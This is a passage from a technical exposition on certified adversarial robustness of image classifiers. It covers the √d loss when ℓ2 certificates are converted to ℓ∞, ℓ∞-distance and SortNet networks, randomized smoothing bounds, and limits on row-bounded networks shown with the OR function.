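The Gaussian row follows from two averages. A standard Gaussian number has mean absolute value √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 and mean square 1, so ‖g‖1 is about 0.8·d and ‖g‖2 is about √d. Their ratio is 0.8·√d, or about 44. With such a gradient, four fifths of the √d factor is real, and a perfect ℓ∞ analysis would enlarge the converted radius by only 25%. The result is similar for the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails and more entries near zero. The conversion badly underestimates the radius only when a small minority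 of the coordinates carries nearly all of the slope.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own h and g. The nearest boundary determines the radius, and it can belong to one rival class in ℓ2 and a different one in ℓ∞.

### Three problems with exact answers

Linear classifiers show what we can and cannot learn from n, because their radii in both norms have exact formulas. If two classes have one example each, at v and −v, and a classifier predicts by the sign of w · x, then both examples are at distance |w · v|/‖w‖2 from the boundary in ℓ2 and |w · v|/‖w‖1 in ℓ∞. Setting w = v gives the largest possible ℓ2 radius, ‖v‖2.

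In each of the three problems below, the largest entry of v is a. No classifier can then guarantee an ℓ∞ radius above a at both examples, because both balls would contain the origin, which can have only one label.

In Problem A, the classes differ equally in every coordinate, so v = (a, a, …, a). The ℓ2-optimal classifier weights all coordinates equally, which gives r2 = a√d ≈ 55.4a. Its true ℓ∞ radius is a·d/d = a, the largest any classifier can achieve. Dividing r2 by √d also gives a, so the conversion loses nothing. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate also has r∞ = a, but its ℓ2 radius is only a.

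In **Problem B**, the classes differ in only one coordinate, so v = (a, 0, …, 0). The ℓ2-optimal classifier depends only on that coordinate, and its radius is a in both norms because changes to the others have no effect. The conversion gives a radius of only a/√d ≈ 0.018a, so the 98% loss is an artefact of the conversion.

**Problem C: one strong coordinate and many faint ones.** Here the first entry of v is a and each of the others is a/√(d − 1). The faint entries together have the same Euclidean length as the strong one, so the ℓ2-optimal classifier uses them all and has r2 = a√2. Its true ℓ∞ radius is

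2a² / (a + a√(d − 1)) = 2a / (1 + √(d − 1)) ≈ 0.035a.

A classifier that reads the first coordinate alone has r∞ = a, about 28 times as much.

| Problem and classifier | r2 | Converted r∞ | True r∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ℓ2-optimal | 55.4a | a | a |
| A, first coordinate only | a | 0.018a | a |
| B, ℓ2-optimal (first coordinate only) | a | 0.018a | a |
| C, ℓ2-optimal | 1.41a | 0.026a | 0.035a |
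| C, first coordinate only | a | 0.018a | a |

In Problem C, let a be 0.25, so that the strong coordinate is about 64 grey levels from mid-grey and each faint one about 1.15. Moving every coordinate 2.3 levels towards the other class is enough to change the prediction. The strong coordinate is still about 61.5 levels from mid-grey, but each faint one crosses mid-grey and ends up almost as far on the other side, so 3,071 of the 3,072 coordinates now indicate the wrong class.

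The faint coordinates raise the ℓ2 radius by 41% and lower the ℓ∞ radius by 96%. A training loss that rewards ℓ2 margin therefore favours the classifier that uses them. The drop in ℓ∞ radius is real, and the conversion exaggerates it only slightly, giving a radius of 0.026a when the true value is 0.035a.

In problem C, n is about 1,590 even though the first coordinate accounts for half of the gradient's squared length, so a gradient with one dominant coordinate is not necessarily sparse. A large n also does not by itself mean that a classifier is fragile. In problem A, n takes its maximum value, d, and the ℓ∞ radius is the best possible, because every coordinate that the classifier uses separates the classes by the full amount. The classifier in C does worse because it uses thousands of coordinates that hardly separate the classes.

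### What the gradients of trained networks look like

Which of these problems do real image classifiers resemble? *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018), the classic study of this question, concerns ordinary networks and begins with them before training. Initial weights are usually drawn at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to the neuron, which keeps the signal at a steady size from layer to layer. If a neuron reads d pixels, each weight then has a typical size of 1/√d. The squares of the d weights add up to about 1, whatever d is, but their absolute values add up to about √d.

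The theorems extend this to deep fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, under assumptions that hold well at initialization, such as independent weights across layers. The ℓ2 norm of a score's gradient does not depend on d, and its ℓ1 norm grows as √d. In the terms used here, n grows in proportion to d. Goodfellow and co-workers had earlier predicted from a linear model that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d, because they did not account for the weights shrinking as d grows.

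Training could in principle undo this, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained similar convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images at different sizes. They enlarged the images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which adds no information. A network could average the copies and lose nothing in ℓ∞, as the previous section explained, but the networks did not learn to do so under ordinary training. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew linearly with √d, and small ℓ∞ attacks succeeded more often on the larger images.

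Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks weakened the trend and, at high enough strength, removed it, but by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability became essentially the same at every image size, as if the networks first shrank the images back to 32 × 32. On about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, which contain real detail, vulnerability still depended on dimension, but adversarially trained networks reached a better trade-off on the original 256 × 256 images than on shrunken copies.

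Another of their experiments bears more directly on n. They trained networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10 with several defences, including penalties on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, penalties on its ℓ2 norm, and training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Across all the networks, the average ℓ1 norm was almost exactly proportional to the average ℓ2 norm, whatever the defence. Even a direct penalty on the ℓ1 norm therefore made the gradients smaller without making them noticeably sparser. The authors suggest that the gradient entries behave like uncorrelated variables of equal variance, which would put these networks near the Gaussian row of the table.

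These measurements are good evidence that most of the √d loss is real for ordinary convolutional networks of that period, but they are only suggestive for ℓ2-Lipschitz networks. They used gradients of the training loss rather than of score differences, they are averages over images, and none of the networks had orthogonal layers. Still, nothing in an ℓ2 constraint favours sparse gradients. A dense random orthogonal first layer makes the gradient point in a nearly random direction, and a random direction in d dimensions has an effective number n of about 2d/π. How training then changes n has to be measured, which takes one backward pass per value.

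Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that a remedy might need architectures that constrain the gradients. ℓ∞-distance networks, which appeared three years later, do exactly this.

### One-coordinate gradients in ℓ∞-distance networks

At almost every input, a single ℓ∞-distance neuron responds to only one coordinate, the one where the input differs most from w, with a slope of 1 or −1. In a deep network, that coordinate is the output of a neuron in the layer below, which also responds to only one coordinate of its input, and so on down to a single pixel value. The gradient of each score therefore has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, at almost every input, however many layers the network has.

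This sparsity made the networks hard to train. Zhang and colleagues found that training from a random start updated fewer than 1% of the parameters in an epoch. They therefore began with an ℓp distance at p = 8, whose gradient spreads over many coordinates. They gradually raised p to 1,000, then switched to the true maximum for the last epochs.

If a score's gradient has a single nonzero entry, of size 1, the gradient's ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are all 1, so the score's local slope is the same under all three budgets. An attacker who may change all 3,072 values by ε has no local advantage over one who may change a single value by ε. The ℓ∞ certificate converts to an ℓ2 certificate with the same radius, and locally that radius is close to the true one, because restricting the attacker to the much smaller ℓ2 ball adds almost no robustness.

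The "almost" is needed because the margin is a difference between two scores. If the winning score depends on one pixel value and the rival score on another, g has two entries of size 1, so ‖g‖1 = 2, ‖g‖2 = √2 and n = 2. For a margin m, the local estimate of the distance is then m/√2 in ℓ2 and m/2 in ℓ∞. If both scores depend on the same pixel value and move in opposite directions, g has one entry of size 2, so both estimates are m/2 and the factor of √2 disappears.

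All of this holds only until another coordinate takes over as the largest. A classifier built from one neuron shows how much that can matter. Let it predict "far" when the ℓ∞ distance from x to w is above 0.4 and "near" otherwise, and take two images:

- In the first image, every pixel value differs from w by 0.3. Raising a single difference by slightly more than 0.1 changes the prediction to "far". The distance to the boundary is 0.1 in ℓ∞ and also 0.1 in ℓ2.
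- In the second image, every pixel value differs from w by 0.5. To change the prediction to "near", every one of the 3,072 differences has to shrink by 0.1. The distance to the boundary is still 0.1 in ℓ∞, but in ℓ2 it is 0.1·√3,072 ≈ 5.5.

The ℓ∞ radius, used unchanged as an ℓ2 radius, is exact for the first image but 55 times too small for the second. The gradient does not reveal this gap. If one difference in the second image is 0.501 instead of 0.5, the gradient has a single nonzero entry, but it describes only the first 0.001 of the change. After that, another coordinate has the largest difference, and then another. Lowering the maximum difference requires lowering every difference close to it, while raising it requires changing only one coordinate. The true ℓ2 radius of an ℓ∞-distance network can therefore be anywhere from its ℓ∞ radius to √d times that, depending on how many coordinates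 are nearly tied for the largest difference on the way to the boundary.

SortNet spreads the gradient a little. In its practical version, a neuron gives weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1) to the k-th largest entry, with slopes of 1 or −1 below that. The weights sum to almost exactly 1 and their squares sum to (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), so for one neuron

n ≈ (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

This is 1 at ρ = 0, the ℓ∞-distance case, and about 1.9 at ρ = 0.3, which Zhang and colleagues found to work well in most settings. At test time they keep only the ten largest entries, because the remaining weights are negligible.

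These numbers multiply across layers if the neurons in each layer depend on separate coordinates. The CIFAR-10 SortNets have six layers, and training drops hidden values at random but never input values, so the first layer is a plain maximum. The other five layers give n ≈ 4.5 for one score with ρ = 0.15, the setting for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and about 13 with ρ = 0.25, the setting for 2/255. The corresponding ℓ2 slopes are lower than the ℓ∞ slope by factors of about 2.1 and 3.6, a modest local gain compared with √d ≈ 55.

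### What randomized smoothing adds

Randomized smoothing has something that deterministic networks lack, a theorem that its ℓ∞ certificates must shrink with dimension. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* considers noise that is independent across coordinates, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution and standard deviation σ in each. Let P1 and P2 be the shares of the vote for the top two classes, with P1 at least one half. The largest ℓp radius that such noise can certify from these shares is at most

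σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − P1) + 1/√P2).

For p > 2, with σ and the vote shares fixed, the upper bound on the certified radius falls as d^(1/p − 1/2), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, P1 = 0.99 and P2 = 0.01, the bound is about 8 grey levels, while plain Gaussian smoothing with conversion from ℓ2 certifies about 2.7. Other independent noise could therefore certify a radius at most about three times larger here. For the family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, the paper proves a tighter bound when P1 is close to 1.

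Matching the shape of the noise to the ℓ∞ threat model increases the loss. For noise drawn uniformly from a cube of half-side b, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d. With b = 0.5, the noise can turn a mid-grey pixel black or white, but the certified radius on CIFAR-10 is still less than a tenth of a grey level.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all coordinates. If every coordinate moves by ε, the sum moves by d·ε. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent noise terms partly cancel. A shift of order σ/√d per coordinate is therefore enough to change the vote. This is the same case as the equal-weight gradient, with n = d.

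Certificates for ℓ2-Lipschitz networks have the same limitation. The smoothing certificate uses only the vote shares, and the margin formula uses only the margin and the Lipschitz constant. Each must therefore hold for every classifier with those values, including one that weights all coordinates equally. In that sense, the theorem supports treating the √d loss as a general feature of methods that control ℓ2 sensitivity.

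It covers all base classifiers at once, like the earlier result of Blum and colleagues, and does not prove that a given deterministic network is fragile. It also does not apply to certificates that use more information, such as the network's weights. The ℓ∞ radius of deterministic classifiers need not fall as 1/√d, since problem A has a radius of a in every dimension and an ℓ∞-distance network certifies a radius of m/2, with no factor of d. Zhang and colleagues noticed a similar divide in their results on the expressive power of Lipschitz networks, which get worse when p goes from 2 to a large value, and left the reason for the parallel open.

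A later upper bound on the ℓ2 radius of smoothing contains a factor of 1/√d, but the bound does not fall with dimension when the noise is Gaussian with a fixed σ per pixel value. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) restates this result from Wu and co-workers: the ℓ2 radius is at most 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For fixed σ, the ball's radius grows as σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d. The bound falls with dimension only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, as in the paper's plot, which uses σ = 1/√d. The paper's remedy splits the image into two smaller ones of m and n′ pixel values and smooths each separately, which replaces 1/√d by a multiple of 1/√m + 1/√n′. With equal halves, that sum still falls as 1/√d, so the split improves only the constant.

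### How much a sharper bound can recover

A converted radius can be too small for two reasons, which need different remedies: the ℓ2 certificate may be loose, and the conversion to ℓ∞ may lose more. Brau and colleagues point out that the margin of a 1-Lipschitz classifier underestimates the distance to the boundary wherever the gradient is shorter than 1. They describe signed distance classifiers, which aim for a gradient of length exactly 1 so that the certificate equals the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. This removes the looseness in the ℓ2 certificate but not the loss from conversion. The classifier in problem B has a gradient of length 1 everywhere and an exact ℓ2 certificate, yet its converted ℓ∞ radius is still 55 times too small.

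Removing the second kind of loss requires bounding ‖g‖1 directly from the weights instead of through ‖g‖2. For the ℓ2-optimal classifiers above, a perfect bound would enlarge the converted radius by a factor of 55 in B and 1.4 in C, and leave it unchanged in A. For a Gaussian-like gradient, the factor would be 1.25.

Several methods compute such bounds:

- *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) writes the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient as the maximum of a polynomial and bounds that maximum from above. It needs a differentiable activation.
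- Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive two new bounds for fully connected and convolutional networks, with an emphasis on ℓ1 and ℓ∞.
- *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) handles the sorting activations that ℓ2-Lipschitz networks commonly use. It extends LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, to MaxMin and GroupSort, and yields both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ constants. Rewriting MaxMin in terms of ReLU and applying the older method fails to recover even the fact that MaxMin is 1-Lipschitz.

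The third method fits the present problem best, because a designer could take a trained ℓ2-Lipschitz network and bound its ℓ∞ constant without conversion. The calculation happens once, after training, and each certificate still needs only one forward pass. The obstacle is network size, because the large semidefinite programs behind standard estimates scale poorly as networks grow, as Xu (2025) notes in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*.

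A global constant also has to cover the worst gradient anywhere in the input space. A network's output might depend on one pixel near a particular image and on thousands of pixels elsewhere, and the global ℓ∞ constant would have to account for the thousands. Local Lipschitz constants avoid this by considering only inputs near the image. Xu reports significantly tighter bounds from local information than from global methods. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan, 2020) computes the local constant exactly for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with a mixed-integer program that searches over which ReLUs are active. This would give the network's exact maximum steepness in a given ℓ∞ ball, but the same paper proves that even approximating Lipschitz constants is hard in general, and Luo describes exact methods of this type as limited to small networks.

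Between the two extremes, *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes an approach from earlier work that combines bound propagation with branching, which splits the problem into smaller cases. This approach comes close to the exact answer and runs on somewhat larger models. Some tools that need less computation only look like certificates. The CLEVER score estimates the largest gradient near the image by extrapolating from samples, so it can miss a steep region. It can help indicate whether a loss is real, but it cannot prove that a prediction is safe. Every local method also loses part of the appeal of by-construction certificates, because it needs a separate calculation for each image.

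Gradient information helps least where dimension hurts most. The previous section gave a sharper box bound for smooth networks, which Entesari and Fazlyab credit to earlier work by Sharifi and Fazlyab. It beats the simple bound, with its term L·ε·√d, only when

ε < 2(L√d − ‖g‖1) / (L′·d).

L′ is again the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Suppose that L, L′ and ‖g‖2 all equal 1 on CIFAR-10. The sharper bound then helps for boxes of up to 9 grey levels if the gradient has one nonzero entry, but only up to about 1.9 if the gradient is Gaussian-like. Entesari and Fazlyab used a flight controller with six inputs in their experiments, so √d is about 2.4 and the √d loss is minor.

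The true radius is at least as large as any certificate and at most as large as the smallest successful attack, so an ℓ∞ attack that succeeds just beyond the converted radius proves that the loss is real for that image. A failed attack proves nothing, but the gap between attacked and certified accuracy on a test set gives the share of images whose status is unknown. Zhang and colleagues report both figures for networks native to ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, SortNet has 41.50% accuracy under attack and 40.39% certified accuracy, so about 1% of the images are undecided. An earlier MaxMin network on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 has 34% accuracy under attack and 2% certified accuracy. Its certificates could be far too cautious for about a third of the test set, or the attack could have missed perturbations that exist.

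## Why can an architecture not simply be given another norm?

The √d factor comes from using an ℓ2 certificate against ℓ∞ perturbations, so a designer might try to control the network in ℓ∞ from the start. The obvious way is to keep ordinary layers, each a weight matrix followed by an elementwise activation, and bound every matrix's operator norm by 1 in ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2. The absolute values in each row must then sum to at most 1. With 1-Lipschitz activations, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and the margin formula gives r∞ = m/2 with no factor of d.

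These certificates are valid, but on some very simple tasks the row constraint rules out a large margin.

### What the row constraint does to a neuron

Apart from signs, a neuron under this constraint computes a weighted average. If it depends equally on k inputs, each weight is at most 1/k, so changing one input by 1 moves the output by at most 1/k. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the squares of the weights sum to at most 1, so each weight can be as large as 1/√k. If a neuron weights all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, each weight can be at most 1/3,072 under the first constraint and about 1/55 under the second.

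Small weights do no harm when the evidence is spread evenly across the coordinates. In problem A of the previous section, the classes differ by the same amount in every coordinate, and an averaging neuron achieves the best possible ℓ∞ radius. Small weights become a problem when any single coordinate may have to decide the class.

A milder version of the problem appears with only one input. A ReLU network can build |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but its output row is (1, 1), which sums to 2. Halving the weights satisfies the constraint but yields |x|/2. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026) cites a proof by Huster and co-workers that no ReLU network under this constraint can approximate |x| arbitrarily well on [−1, 1]. A network that sorts the pair (x, −x) and returns the larger entry computes |x| exactly.

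*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* attributes such failures to the activation. An increasing activation that is not a straight line must have a slope below 1 somewhere, so some of the gradient is lost there. Using the absolute value as the activation would avoid this loss, but in 2022 Zhang and colleagues proved that no choice of activation is enough once there are two inputs.

### The OR function

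Their argument uses Boolean data, in which every coordinate is 0 or 1. Any two different points are then at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the classes are well separated under any labelling. A nearest-neighbour classifier scores each class by minus the ℓ∞ distance to its closest example, which makes every score 1-Lipschitz. At each example the correct class scores 0 and the other scores −1, so the margin is 1 and r∞ = 1/2. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius at both of two examples with different labels, because the balls around them would overlap.

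The OR function assigns a point to class 1 if at least one coordinate is 1. This example uses just d + 1 points: the origin, which belongs to class 0, and e1, …, ed, which each have a single 1 and belong to class 1.

When the input moves from the origin to ei, the output of a row-bounded neuron in the first layer changes by at most |wi|. Summed over all d points ei, these changes come to at most |w1| + … + |wd| ≤ 1. A second-layer neuron combines first-layer neurons with weights whose absolute values also sum to at most 1, so its changes also sum to at most 1. The same argument applies to every later layer. The d changes in each class score therefore sum to at most 1, regardless of the network's depth, width or choice of 1-Lipschitz activations.

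Two scores have a total of 2, so for some i their changes add up to at most 2/d. Between the origin and that e_i, the lead has to switch from class 0 to class 1, and the two leads together cannot exceed 2/d. At least one is therefore at most 1/d, which gives a certified radius of at most 1/(2d).

For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the best certificates on this dataset are:

| Type of guarantee | Largest r∞ | In grey levels |
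|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | 1/2 | 127.5 |
| ℓ2-Lipschitz network, converted to ℓ∞ | 1/(2√d) | 2.3 |
| Ordinary layers with bounded rows | 1/(2d) | 0.04 |

The middle row holds because the origin is at Euclidean distance 1 from every eᵢ, which allows an ℓ2 radius of 1/2 before conversion. The attempted repair is therefore worse here than the conversion it was meant to avoid, by another factor of √d. This extra loss comes from the layers' limited expressive power, not from a change of norm. A function with the required slope exists, but these layers cannot compute it.

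OR, AND, majority and parity are symmetric Boolean functions, whose values depend only on how many inputs are 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every non-constant symmetric function, some dataset limits row-bounded networks to a certified radius of 1/(2d). They take two consecutive counts of ones that have different labels and form every pair of points, one with each count, that differ in a single coordinate. Each coordinate is the differing one in exactly 1/d of the pairs. For majority, this takes exponentially many examples, but d + 1 well-chosen examples still impose a limit of 1/d. The limit of 1/(2d) is exact, since a single averaging layer with a suitable activation reaches it.

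The theorem limits the certified radius, and the true radius can be much larger. For two inputs,

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

A row-bounded layer can compute both terms, but adding them needs the output row (1, 1), which breaks the row bound, so the network can only compute max(a, b)/2. If d is a power of two, repeating this on pairs of pairs gives the maximum of d inputs divided by d. A classifier that compares this number with 1/(2d) solves the OR task with a true ℓ∞ radius of 1/2, but its margin is 1/d, so its certificate is only 1/(2d). The certificate is too small because it uses the layer-by-layer bound of 1 on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, which is actually 1/d.

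On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, the limit would be 1/1,568 ≈ 0.0006, while the usual test radius is 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this low limit explains why row-bounded networks do badly on MNIST. The explanation is plausible but goes beyond the theorem, because the hard OR examples differ in only one input, while two handwritten digits differ in many pixels.

### Order statistics and the role of the activation

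The same count shows that row-bounded networks cannot approximate the maximum, or more generally the k-th largest entry of a vector. Between the origin and each ei, the maximum rises by 1, but for some i the network's output changes by at most 1/d. Its errors at those two points therefore add up to at least 1 − 1/d, and one of them is at least

1/2 − 1/(2d).

This is 1/4 with two inputs and 0.4998 with 3,072. A network that always outputs 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2 on the unit cube, so with 3,072 inputs the best row-bounded network hardly improves on it. There is always a cube of half-side at least 1/20 on which the row-bounded network is wrong by at least 1/20, so its errors are not confined to isolated points.

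This settled a question from earlier work, which had found that networks whose activations have three linear pieces can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of one variable, but had left open whether the same holds in higher dimensions.

In ℓ2, ordinary layers have no such limit. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (November 2026) proves that plain ReLU networks can approximate every ℓ2 1-Lipschitz map arbitrarily well on bounded sets, even if the largest singular value of each matrix is at most 1. The result covers maps with several outputs, which a classifier needs and which Brau and colleagues had called an open case a month earlier. It also extends to MaxMin networks, because MaxMin turns the pair (x, 0) into ReLU(x) and a second number that the next layer can ignore. Since the same activation succeeds in ℓ2 and fails in ℓ∞, the row constraint must cause much of the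 failure.

Such theorems are a poor guide to what training achieves at a realistic size. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* trained ℓ2-constrained networks to reproduce cone-shaped functions of up to 512 inputs. At 512 inputs, where a perfect fit would score 1, seven-layer networks scored 0.49 with ReLU and 0.88 with MaxMin. A three-layer network that sorted the whole layer scored 1.00.

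### How sorting and distances avoid the limit

Fixed weights have to divide their total among the inputs in advance, but the maximum gives full weight to whichever input is largest. On the OR examples, the maximum therefore changes by 1 in all d comparisons. It is still 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ because at any one point it depends on only one input.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron computes the maximum of its inputs if every entry of w is −c and the bias is −c, for a large enough c, since |xi + c| − c = xi. It can also compute the OR of any selection of Boolean inputs and their negations. For this, the bias is −1, and wi is −1 if the OR includes xi, 2 if it includes the negation of xi, and 1/2 if it includes neither. The difference |xi − wi| is then 2 if the included term is true, 1 if it is false, and 1/2 if the input is ignored. The neuron outputs the largest difference minus 1, which is 1 if any included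 term is true and 0 otherwise.

Every Boolean function can be written as an OR of ANDs, and an AND is the negation of an OR of negated inputs. A first layer of ℓ∞-distance neurons can compute the inner ORs, and one neuron in the second layer can negate and combine them. Two layers are therefore enough for any Boolean function, and Zhang and colleagues prove the same for order statistics on bounded inputs. But the network may be extremely wide. Their two-layer construction of the median uses one neuron for every subset containing half the inputs, while a deeper network needs only polynomially many neurons.

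MaxMin networks also escape the 1/(2d) limit, but they need depth. Each MaxMin operation compares only two numbers, so the total change in the OR argument can at most double from one such layer to the next. With M layers, where M is at most log₂ d, the error on any order statistic is therefore at least

1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

At CIFAR-10 size, a MaxMin network with 11 layers or fewer has an error of at least 0.25 on some input. With four layers, the error is at least 0.499. A depth proportional to log d is sufficient, because a MaxMin network can implement a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of pairwise comparisons that sorts any list.

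A MaxMin network needs depth proportional to d to be able to compute every Boolean function of d variables. The weights do not help with this task, so the network reduces to a circuit of two-input logic gates. A circuit with M layers and one output has at most 2^(M+1) − 1 gates, and Shannon showed that most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2^d/d gates. For 3,072 inputs, that means thousands of layers. But most Boolean functions amount to random labels on the corners of the cube, which image classes do not resemble, so the logarithmic result is more relevant in practice. Even logarithmic depth is hard to reach, because deep MaxMin networks are difficult to train.

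For smooth functions of a few variables, MaxMin does much better. González-Sanz and colleagues consider functions of q inputs that have, roughly speaking, α bounded derivatives, with α above 1. MaxMin networks with bounded rows in the hidden layers reach an error of ε with about ε^(−q/α) parameters, which is close to optimal, and their Lipschitz constant does not grow as ε shrinks. This does not contradict the depth bounds, because the maximum is not smooth: it has a kink wherever two inputs tie for largest. For q = 3,072 and α = 2, however, halving the error would multiply the number of parameters by 2^1,536.

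### Putting Euclidean distance in the neuron

As the first section explained, a layer of ℓ2-distance neurons need not be 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, because several neurons can respond to the same input change. Even two identical neurons can make the final score change by more than the ℓ2 norm of the input change.

Suppose a layer has two neurons that both compute ‖x‖2, and the input moves from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.8), a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Each neuron's output rises from 0.5 to 1, so the layer's output moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), a Euclidean distance of 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.71. If a neuron in the next layer also computes the Euclidean norm of its input, its output rises by 0.71 too. The final score has therefore changed by more than the input, although every neuron is 1-Lipschitz.

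With k neurons and ℓp distance, the factor is k^(1/p), which equals 1 only for ℓ∞. For Euclidean distance and the 5,120 neurons per layer in the ℓ∞-distance networks of Zhang and colleagues, it would be about 72 per layer. Dividing each layer's output by 72 would restore the guarantee, but a change that affects only one neuron would then shrink 72-fold at every layer. AdderNet, which uses ℓ1 distances to avoid multiplications, has the largest factor, k. The 2021 paper points out that AdderNet would have no ℓ1 guarantee even without batch normalisation, a rescaling step that also changes the Lipschitz constant.

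The substitution works in the first layer if the later layers use ℓ∞. The output of an ℓ2-distance neuron changes by at most the Euclidean distance that the input moves. The same bound holds for the largest change across the layer, and an ℓ∞-native layer above it needs no other bound. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* bases its universality theorem on a similar arrangement. For ℓ2 inputs, each row of the first matrix has Euclidean length at most 1, and each row of the later matrices has entries whose absolute values sum to at most 1. With MaxMin activations, these networks can approximate any scalar function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. The certified radius falls only from m/√2 to m/2, because each class score can move by the full size of the perturbation.

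Attaching an ℓ∞ input to an ℓ2-native network is harder. The first layer would have to map a cube of half-side 1 into a Euclidean ball of radius 1. An orthogonal matrix can do this only if it is divided by √d, which brings back the full conversion factor.

### Rotations of the sphere and the cube

ℓ2-Lipschitz networks can be deep because orthogonal matrices mix coordinates without shrinking anything. The corresponding matrices for ℓ∞ are the ones that map the cube onto itself, and there are very few. A square matrix preserves ℓ∞ length only if it is a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and flips some of their signs.

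If a square matrix preserves the ℓ∞ norm, each column must contain an entry of absolute value 1, because column j is the image of a step of size 1 in coordinate j. The absolute values in each row sum to at most 1, so a row with such an entry has zeros elsewhere. There are as many rows as columns, so every row has exactly one such entry, and the matrix is a signed permutation. *The p-norm of some matrices* (Nagisa, 2022) proves the same result for every ℓp norm except ℓ2. According to *Random Geometric Graphs and Isometries of Normed Spaces* (2015), the only maps of the space to itself that preserve all ℓ∞ distances, even among nonlinear maps, are signed permutations followed by a shift.

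In the plane, the ℓ2 unit ball is bounded by a circle, which can turn through any angle, but the ℓ∞ ball is a square, which has only eight symmetries. For 3,072 coordinates, the matrices that preserve the ℓ2 norm are the orthogonal matrices, a continuous family with about 4.7 million free parameters that can be adjusted in small steps during training. Only signed permutations preserve the ℓ∞ norm. They cannot combine two inputs, and there is no gradual path from one to another. Constructions such as the Cayley transform therefore have no useful ℓ∞ counterpart.

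A square ℓ∞ layer that mixes its inputs has to shrink some perturbations. For example, the sum-and-difference layer from the first section, scaled to satisfy the row constraint, sends (a, b) to ((a + b)/2, (a − b)/2). It keeps the ℓ∞ norm of (0.1, 0.1) but halves that of (0.1, 0). Two such layers return the original input divided by 2, and ten return it divided by 32. The margin shrinks by the same factor, so scaling the layers reduces the certified radius as much as dividing by the ℓ∞ bound of 32 does for the unscaled ones.

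A layer with more outputs than inputs can mix coordinates and still preserve ℓ∞ length, but only if its outputs also include a copy of every input coordinate, up to sign. The universality proof for ℓ∞-distance networks relies on such copies.

### What universal approximation costs

That proof, in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, shows that ℓ∞-distance networks can approximate any function f that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ on a bounded set. It chooses a fine grid of points z and builds a pyramid over each:

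f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞.

Because f is 1-Lipschitz, no pyramid rises above it. Near a grid point, that point's pyramid is only slightly below f, so the maximum of all the pyramids approximates f well everywhere. The proof uses a deep network with at most d + 2 neurons per layer. Of these, d copy the input, one computes the current pyramid, and one stores the largest value so far.

The formula also fits into two very wide layers, one for the distances and one for the maximum. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) had noted that nobody had yet proved universality for Lipschitz networks of any fixed depth. For images, however, the layers would be too wide to build, because an error of at most 0.1 requires ten grid points per coordinate, or 10^3,072 pyramids for CIFAR-10.

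The theorem also covers functions that are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, after scaling. If f is such a function, then

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖2 ≤ √d · ‖x − y‖∞,

so f/√d is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. Dividing all the scores by √d does not change which one is highest. An ℓ∞-distance network can therefore imitate any ℓ2-Lipschitz classifier as closely as desired, but with margins that are √d times smaller. For the CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.28, the margin falls to about 0.005 and the certified ℓ∞ radius is about 0.0025, or 0.6 of a grey level. Converting the original ℓ2 certificate gave 0.9, which is better by the usual factor of √2.

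The full √d is the worst case. Dividing by the largest ℓ1 norm of any score's gradient is enough, and this norm is smaller if the network depends on few coordinates at a time. But copying an ℓ2-trained classifier cannot make it more robust in ℓ∞. A larger ℓ∞ radius requires a different function, trained for its ℓ∞ margin.

No scaling is needed in the opposite direction, because a score that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ is also 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* implies that an ℓ2-constrained network can approximate the maximum function arbitrarily closely, and so solve the OR task with a true ℓ∞ radius of almost 127 grey levels. The ℓ∞ radius certified from its layer constraints would still be only 2.3 grey levels.

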